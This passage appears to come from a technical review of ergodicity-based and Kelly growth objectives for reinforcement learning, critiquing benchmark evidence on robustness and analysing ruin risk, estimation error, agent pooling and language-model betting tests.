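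Neither explanation establishes what a designer should maximize. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, objects that Peters seems to mix claims about what people do with claims about what they should do. If people do adapt their choices to compounding, then maximizing growth is a plausible description of human behaviour. That alone is not a reason to build it into a machine, because people also have habits that nobody would want a machine to copy.

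### Many functions have ergodic changes

Ergodicity alone isn't enough to identify the right goal, because infinitely many functions of wealth have ergodic changes. The simplest is a constant, whose changes are always zero, so an agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

The definition of an ergodicity transformation rules out constants by requiring an increasing function, but this still leaves many candidates. In the coin toss, for example, one could use

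h(W) = ln W + ½ sin(ln W).

This function always rises with wealth, and the sine term changes its value by at most 0.5. Over a long run, h therefore grows at the same average rate as ln W. The expected change per round also approaches that rate, so the changes are ergodic in the asymptotic sense. But under this function, an agent with a wealth of 100 that looks one round ahead would stake about 52% of it, about twice the Kelly stake.

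Peters and Adamou set a stricter condition, that the changes must have the same distribution at every level of wealth. This excludes the wave and leaves only the logarithm, up to scale and an added constant. Uniqueness doesn't explain why anyone should maximize the function, though. They argue for maximizing it because the policy under which h grows faster will almost surely end with more wealth. Samuelson accepted this but didn't think it settled what to choose.

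### Reward as value and reward as a resource

Much of the dispute depends on what the reward measures. Reinforcement learning traditionally relies on the *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton and Barto's textbook states as the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. On this view, the reward already accounts for how much the designer values each outcome and for any dislike of risk, so transforming it changes the goal.

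Suppose a rescue robot receives one point for each person it saves, because the designer considers every life equally important. It can save four people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving ten. The expected number of lives is higher with the gamble, at five. If the designer rewards changes in the logarithm of the total instead, the choice depends on how many people the robot has already saved:

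- With fewer than eight, it takes the certain rescue.
- With more than eight, it takes the gamble.

With exactly eight earlier rescues, the two options are equal, because √(8 × 18) = 12. But if each life counts the same, the number of earlier rescues shouldn't matter. A designer may have good reasons to prefer the certain rescue, but should then put that preference in the reward in a way that doesn't depend on earlier successes.

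In the coin toss, the reward measures money, a resource whose value depends on what the owner can do with it. A transformation can describe that value. With the logarithm, each doubling of wealth is worth the same, whether from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Training an agent on log-returns corrects the reward, but the agent still maximizes an expected sum of rewards, as the reward hypothesis requires.

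The choice of transformation depends on what the owner wants the resource for, as well as on how it grows. Suppose two owners each let an agent play ten rounds of the same coin toss, starting with 100 dollars. One will give the proceeds to a large vaccination programme, where every dollar buys one more dose. The other needs the money to live on. A full stake gives an average of 163 dollars and a median of 59, while the Kelly stake gives an average of 113 and a median of 106. The full stake is better for the first owner if they care about the expected number of doses. The second owner has good reason to prefer the Kelly stake.

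The argument from dynamics is more convincing when the resource can only be used to produce more of itself and the process has no planned end. A utility function then has no final sum to apply to, and the owner can reasonably ask which policy will eventually stay ahead. A permanent investment fund comes close to this, although most funds pay out money at some point.

### Many copies that share their wealth

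An operator who runs many copies of an agent may be able to get close to the average over runs by having the copies share their gains and losses, like the thousand players who pooled their money after every toss. The result depends on how many copies there are and how often they share.

Suppose N copies play the coin toss, pool their wealth after every round and divide it equally. If k copies get heads with a full stake, each copy's wealth changes by a factor of

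[1.5k + 0.6(N − k)]/N.

The growth rate is the average logarithm of this factor. With two copies, the factor is 1.5 a quarter of the time, 1.05 half the time and 0.6 a quarter of the time, so the growth rate is

¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002.

The table extends the calculation to larger groups and adds the stake that would maximize the growth of the shared wealth.

| Copies | Growth per round, full stake | Best stake for growth |
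|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.053 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.002 | 0.49 |
| 3 | +0.016 | 0.73 |
| 5 | +0.029 | 1.00 |
| 10 | +0.039 | 1.00 |
| 100 | +0.048 | 1.00 |

Three copies are enough to turn the decline into growth. With five or more, the full stake maximizes both growth and expected wealth, so the two objectives no longer conflict in this game. As the group gets larger, its growth rate approaches that of expected wealth, about 0.049. The same happens with geometric Brownian motion, where continuous sharing among N copies reduces the growth lost to fluctuations from σ²/2 to σ²/(2N).

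Sharing only at the end is much less effective. If 1,000 copies each play 1,000 full-stake rounds separately, there is only about a 13% chance that any of them finishes ahead. Pooling what remains can't undo the losses, so the copies need to share often enough that recent winners can support recent losers.

The bets must also be independent. If all the copies bet on the same toss, they win and lose together, and sharing changes nothing. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, by Robson, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner, also treats growth under individual risks and growth under shared risks as different problems. If every copy faces the same toss in some rounds and its own toss in the rest, a full stake leads to growth, even for a very large group, only when fewer than about 48% of the rounds use the same toss. Copies of the same trading program could easily exceed such a limit in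 a crisis, because they would tend to hold the same assets.

An operator should therefore maximize the expected value for each copy when there are many copies, their risks are mostly independent, and gains in one place can quickly replace losses in another. A company that collects its delivery robots' earnings in one account and pays for repairs from it may meet these conditions. If the conditions hold only partly, the operator can still apply the growth objective to the pooled wealth, which allows larger stakes than a single agent could afford. But pooling works only for losses that money can replace. A car manufacturer can spread the cost of crashes over its fleet, but that does not help a passenger who dies in one.

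## Whether the trained policies are more robust and less prone to ruin

Baumann and colleagues argue that training for long-run growth makes policies more robust, meaning that they perform better when test conditions differ from those in training. Robustness is different from a low risk of ruin. A robot arm that misses its target after an engineer fits a longer part isn't robust, but it can keep working. A bettor can go broke even in the game it trained on. The benchmark results give average or median scores but not how often agents fail beyond recovery. For simple bets, we can calculate the risk of large losses directly.

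### The benchmark results

Researchers have tried two of the growth-based methods on standard control tasks.

| Benchmark | Method | Change at test time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Ergodic REINFORCE | Pole length 1 instead of 0.5, episodes of 200 steps instead of 100 | Slightly better than standard REINFORCE |
| Reacher | Ergodic REINFORCE | One link 1.5 long instead of 1 | Succeeds, while standard REINFORCE fails |
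| Lunar Lander | Modified geometric mean, N = 2 | None reported | Higher median than standard multi-step Q-learning for most λ |
| Cart-pole | Modified geometric mean, N = 5 | None reported | Higher median for most λ |

Baumann and colleagues compared standard REINFORCE with ergodic REINFORCE, which refits its transformation after every episode. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes on cart-pole and 500 on reacher, then tested it for 100 episodes under the changed conditions. They ran this comparison five times. On cart-pole, both agents did well, and the ergodic version came closer to the maximum of 200 points. On reacher, both improved during training, but standard REINFORCE ended the test with a reward close to the lowest possible.

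They chose to change the environment because of a 1994 paper by James, Baras and Elliott, which they cite as linking robustness to heavy-tailed distributions with robustness to a wrong model. That paper is about risk-sensitive control, which uses an exponential objective, so its result does not automatically carry over to a transformation learned from data. The case for ergodic REINFORCE therefore depends on the experiments.

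### Why cart-pole says little about growth

Every step on cart-pole earns the same reward, so the learned transformation is a straight line, even with the misprinted formula in the published pseudocode. If the program divides by a fixed episode length, the transformed score is the ordinary return divided by a constant, so both agents have the same objective.

The small advantage must therefore have another cause. It may come from dividing the score by 100, which can change the size of the updates, or from a difference in how the two agents assigned credit. Many versions of REINFORCE weight each action by the discounted rewards that follow it, whereas the ergodic version gives every action in an episode the same score. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, discounting would give the first action of a full 100-step episode a score of 63 and the last a score of one.

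Chance is another possible cause. With five runs per method, a standard significance test reliably detects only differences at least about twice as large as the typical variation between runs. Five runs can still establish a large effect, because if two methods were equally good, all five runs of the first would beat all five of the second only once in 252 experiments on average.

The changed pole is also a questionable test of robustness. A pole twice as long takes about 40% longer to fall, which should make it easier to balance, although the cart's pushes turn it less. The test doubles the episode length too, and there is no separate result for the original pole over 200 steps, so readers can't tell how much performance either agent lost because of the new pole.

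### What may explain the reacher result

The difference on reacher is much larger, but it is unclear whether ergodicity explains it. Suppose the reward at each step is −d, where d is the distance to the target. The squared change in the return is then d², so the transformation h has slope 1/d by definition. Each step therefore lowers the transformed return by about one, whether the arm is far from the target or almost touching it, and an agent could hardly learn the task from that.

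Since the agent did learn, the program probably used a different formula. If it followed the pseudocode with the missing logarithm restored and the limits of the integral corrected, the slope of h would be d² and the penalty per step would be about d³. Halving the distance would then reduce the penalty to an eighth instead of a half. This would be a reasonable reward for a robot arm because it strongly discourages large errors, but it would not make the changes in h ergodic. A fair test would compare ergodic REINFORCE with an agent trained directly on −d³.

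Baumann and colleagues also used the transformation to choose settings for other algorithms. BOIL (*Bayesian optimization for iterative learning*), an existing method, tries different learning rates and discount factors and scores each choice, giving later training episodes more weight. They replaced this scoring function with their learned transformation. Over five training runs, the average return was similar on cart-pole and better on reacher. The transformation may therefore help compare noisy learning curves, but the agents still trained on ordinary rewards and were not tested under changed conditions. An attempt to use BOIL on the coin toss failed because the returns became too large.

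### Lunar Lander and the weight on growth

Sheng and Baumann report higher medians and means for agents trained with the modified geometric mean. They measured both over 100 episodes and describe no change to the environment, so the results concern performance rather than robustness as defined here.

The Lunar Lander comparison changes both the objective and how rewards are grouped into windows. The baseline uses overlapping windows that move forward one step at a time, while the new method uses separate windows. Sheng and Baumann nevertheless write that they varied only λ, the weight on growth. With a window length of N = 2, the new method needs two new steps per update, while the baseline needs one. If both agents made the same number of updates, the agent trained with the new method had twice as much experience.

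The growth term also has very little influence at moderate weights. When a Lunar Lander agent crashes and loses 100 points, with λ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary part of the objective contributes about −50 to the update and the growth part only −0.1. Increasing λ mainly shrinks large rewards, to about a tenth of their size at λ = 0.9. Neural networks often learn better from smaller numbers, so the smaller rewards alone could improve the result. Comparison with an agent that uses the same windows and has all rewards multiplied by 1 − λ would measure how much the growth term adds.

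On cart-pole, both agents used overlapping windows, so that comparison is cleaner. Each step earned 1 point while the pole stayed up and −1 when it fell. A fall on the last step of a five-step window lowers the ordinary discounted sum by 1.92 points but the growth term by only 0.007. At λ = 0.5, the growth term therefore accounts for about 0.3% of the difference between success and failure, and could change the agent's choice only between actions that are almost equally good.

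A smaller reward scale is a less likely explanation. Sheng and Baumann divided the states of cart-pole into a finite number of groups. If the agent keeps one value per group and action, starting from zero, then multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks actions. Chance in training is more plausible, because Sheng and Baumann do not report how many agents they trained for each λ, and testing one agent for 100 episodes doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. All values of λ are compared with the same baseline, so one unlucky training run for the baseline would make most of them look good. With ten values of λ and a baseline, one agent for each, and no real difference between them, the baseline would come last in about one in eleven experiments.

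### Missing comparisons

None of these benchmark tests includes a risk-sensitive agent. Baumann and colleagues tried the exponential transformation only on the coin toss, and Sheng and Baumann compared their method only with multi-step Q-learning. Verbruggen and colleagues trained agents on repeated bets, used no standard benchmark, and left risk-sensitive methods to future work. A simpler comparison would be with an ordinary agent trained on poles of many lengths. If that agent did as well with a new pole length, changing the objective would offer no practical advantage.

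The benchmarks are also poorly suited to the theory because their rewards do not compound. Sheng and Baumann describe the rewards in cart-pole as "relatively ergodic", while the earlier paper uses the same task as an example of non-ergodic rewards. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 tutorial that the field lacks a principled way to measure how non-ergodic a benchmark is. Without such a measure, it is hard to predict where a growth objective should help most, or to check whether it helps there.

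Average scores can also hide failures. An average of 190 out of 200 steps on cart-pole could mean that every pole fell near the end, or that 5% fell almost immediately and the rest never fell. The second case is much worse for an owner who cannot replace the machine.

### How far a Kelly bettor can fall

Even an agent that maximizes growth perfectly must expect large losses along the way. These losses are easiest to calculate for a bettor whose wealth changes continuously, with an expected gain of μ and a volatility of σ per unit staked. The Kelly stake is again μ/σ². *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this is also a good approximation for discrete bets with a small advantage.

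Suppose the bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes the Kelly fraction. The mean of 1/W, where W is current wealth, then stays constant at 1. The coin toss has the same property at a stake of 0.25:

½ (1/1.125 + 1/0.9) = 1.

Suppose the game stops if wealth W ever falls to some level x. In the runs that stop, 1/W equals 1/x. In the others, wealth grows without limit and 1/W goes to zero. If p is the probability of stopping, the mean of 1/W is p/x. This mean must still equal 1, so p = x. A Kelly bettor therefore has a one-half chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth and a one-tenth chance of ever falling to a tenth of it.

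For a bettor who stakes c times the Kelly fraction, the same argument with a different power of W gives

p = x^(2/c − 1),

and growth is 2c − c² times its maximum.

| Stake as a multiple of Kelly | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 46% |
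| 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Staking half the Kelly fraction (*half Kelly*) keeps three quarters of the full Kelly growth rate and cuts the chance that the bankroll ever halves from one half to one eighth. Staking one and a half times the Kelly fraction gives the same growth as half Kelly but with far greater losses, so it is safer to bet too little than too much. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) describes half Kelly as the more conservative choice, with less variance and more robust results in finite samples.

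The coin toss gives almost the same figures. Wealth changes in jumps, so it can fall slightly past the halfway mark. The chance of ever halving is therefore between 45% and 50% at the Kelly stake and between 10.7% and 12.5% at half that stake. Although 96% of Kelly players are ahead after 1,000 rounds, nearly half drop from their initial 100 to 50 or less at some point.

These probabilities are for losses measured from the starting wealth. Investors usually measure a *drawdown*, the fall from the highest point so far. A 50% drawdown is certain to happen eventually at every stake in the table, because the bettor faces the same risk again after each new high. In the continuous model, with the growth and fluctuations of the coin toss, the average wait for one is about 50 rounds for Kelly and 350 for half Kelly.

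Whether a large drop in capital amounts to ruin depends on what the owner needs. If a trading firm has to close once its capital falls to 20% of the initial amount, a Kelly stake gives it a 20% chance of closing and a half-Kelly stake gives it a 0.8% chance. The growth rate does not depend on this threshold, so the designer has to either include it in the environment, as a state in which income stops, or reduce the stake after training.

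### When the odds are wrong

So far, the bettor has known the odds. A trained agent has to estimate them, and they may change after training. If the coin lands heads with probability q, the best stake is

F = 4.5q − 2.

The right stake is 0.25 at q = 0.50 but only 0.115 at q = 0.47. The table shows growth per round when the agent uses the right stake, the stake for a fair coin, or half the fair-coin stake.

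| True chance of heads | Best stake | Growth at best stake | Growth at 0.25 | Growth at 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.115 | +0.13% | −0.05% | +0.13% |
| 50% | 0.25 | +0.62% | +0.62% | +0.47% |
| 53% | 0.385 | +1.48% | +1.30% | +0.81% |

An error of three percentage points can turn growth into a slow loss. After 1,000 rounds with the worse coin, median wealth falls from 100 to 62 at a stake of 0.25, but rises to 370 at half that stake. The error is also hard to detect, because three points amounts to two standard errors only after about 1,100 tosses.

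In the coin-toss experiments, the agents trained on log-returns and on the learned transformation behaved roughly like players with constant stakes of 0.10 and 0.15. Both stakes would still make wealth grow at q = 0.47, while an agent that had learned the Kelly stake exactly would lose money. The trained agents would therefore be more robust to the change in q because they had not fully maximized growth.

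*KellyBench* gives a general formula for the cost of wrong beliefs. If the true probabilities are p*, the agent believes p and the market's odds imply q, the growth rate of an agent that bets according to its beliefs is

KL(p*, q) − KL(p*, p).

Here KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the coin toss, the market's implied estimate is the break-even probability of 44.4%. When the true probability is 47%, the market's estimate has a divergence of 0.0013 and the agent's estimate of 50% has a divergence of 0.0018. The market's estimate is closer to the truth, so the agent loses. The outcome depends on how accurate the agent's estimate is relative to the market's, not on its absolute accuracy.

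*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents based on language models, says that most implementations bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake because the full stake is too sensitive to estimation error. *KellyBench* describes how Bill Benter did the same when he bet on horse races in Hong Kong. He also limited his stakes because large bets moved the odds against him.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a smaller stake, however. Growth at a given stake is linear in q, so if q is equally likely to be 47% or 53%, average growth at each stake is the same as for a fair coin, and a stake of 0.25 still maximizes it. The main reason to expect overbetting is that agents look for bets that seem favourable, and they have often overestimated the odds of those bets.

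For example, suppose an agent tests 20 coins 100 times each and bets on the one with the most heads. If all of them land heads 44.4% of the time, so that none offers an advantage, the best one will typically land heads in about 54% of its tests. The agent would then stake 42% of its wealth and lose about 1.7% a round. Staking half as much (half Kelly) would reduce the loss but not turn it into a gain.

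### Losses that never occur in training

A growth objective penalizes total loss more heavily than almost any alternative, but only if the loss appears in the training data. Suppose a bet gains 1% in almost every round but loses the whole stake once in 2,000 rounds on average. A record of 1,000 rounds has a 61% chance of containing no loss. On such a record, staking everything maximizes expected return, growth, exponential utility and CVaR, and an agent that learns to do this will lose everything the first time the bet fails.

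With the true odds, the Kelly stake would be about 95%. Holding back the other 5% reduces growth only slightly and prevents total ruin. Maximizing growth would lead to this stake if the estimated probabilities were right, but the logarithm's infinite penalty for losing everything has no effect when the estimated probability of a loss is zero.

The other methods have the same weakness:

- The learned transformation depends on the size of past fluctuations, and in this record every gain is small.
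- The modified geometric mean needs the loss to fall within one of its windows.
- Training on repeated bets could make matters worse. If it works partly because rare wins are missing from the data, as one possible explanation holds, then rare losses will be missing too.

Even the entropic objective, which guards against errors in the assumed model, covers only alternative distributions that reweight outcomes the agent already thinks possible. If an alternative includes an event that the assumed model gives zero probability, its divergence from that model is infinite, so the agent never prepares for that event.

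Ruling out rare failures takes many test episodes. If none of 100 episodes ends in failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure, under conditions that resemble actual use. Designers can also add simulated failures to the training data or cap the stake regardless of what the agent has learned. Baumann and colleagues cite methods that avoid absorbing states by exploring only the part of an environment from which the agent can return. These measures work with any objective, but they require knowledge that past rewards do not provide.

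### Evidence from trading and language models

Trading is a more natural test than cart-pole because profits compound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses a step-by-step version of the Sharpe ratio as its reward, citing the older finding that this gives more consistent returns than maximizing profit. But maximizing profit differs from maximizing log-returns, so this finding does not show how a growth objective would compare.

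*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* is more relevant because it compares log-returns with other rewards, including one that counts only downward movements. The paper uses the downward-only reward because minimizing the largest drawdown directly is cumbersome. A drawdown depends on the previous peak, so an agent would need to remember that peak to know how much each new loss matters.

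Market history makes such comparisons difficult. Suppose one agent's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than another's on average, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of ten points. The average gap would reach two standard errors only after about 100 years of data. Testing on many stocks helps less than one might expect, because they tend to fall together.

Tests of language models provide some evidence about ruin, but not about training for growth. *KellyBench* gave several models a bankroll, historical data and real bookmakers' odds, and asked them to maximize long-run growth over the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, several models were ruined in some runs, and only 3 of 25 runs ended with a profit. Newer models may do better, and the bookmakers' margin of about 5% made the task hard.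 But the rules allowed bets of a penny, so a cautious agent could have kept almost all its money. Telling the models to maximize growth did not prevent ruin when they misjudged their advantage.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compares models that could choose their own stakes with models that had a fixed stake. In 24 paired comparisons with the same maximum bet, the models that chose their stakes went bankrupt more often in 14 cases, equally often in eight and less often in two, even though they bet less on average. A low average stake is therefore not enough to prevent ruin, which also depends on when the agent bets more and whether it stops after losses. These models had not trained on a growth objective either.

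The closest example of such training at scale is *Avalon-M1*, a language model with 120 billion parameters whose training included an objective derived from Kelly's. Its average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during reinforcement learning. The training combined this objective with shared rewards for groups of agents, time limits and several other techniques, so the improvement cannot be credited to the objective. In addition, most of the reported scores measure success on separate tasks, so gains and losses do not compound from one task to the next.

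No independent group appears to have published a replication of the cart-pole, reacher or Lunar Lander results, or a test of these three growth-based methods on large agents. For all three methods, the 2026 tutorial describes only experiments by its authors and their collaborators.
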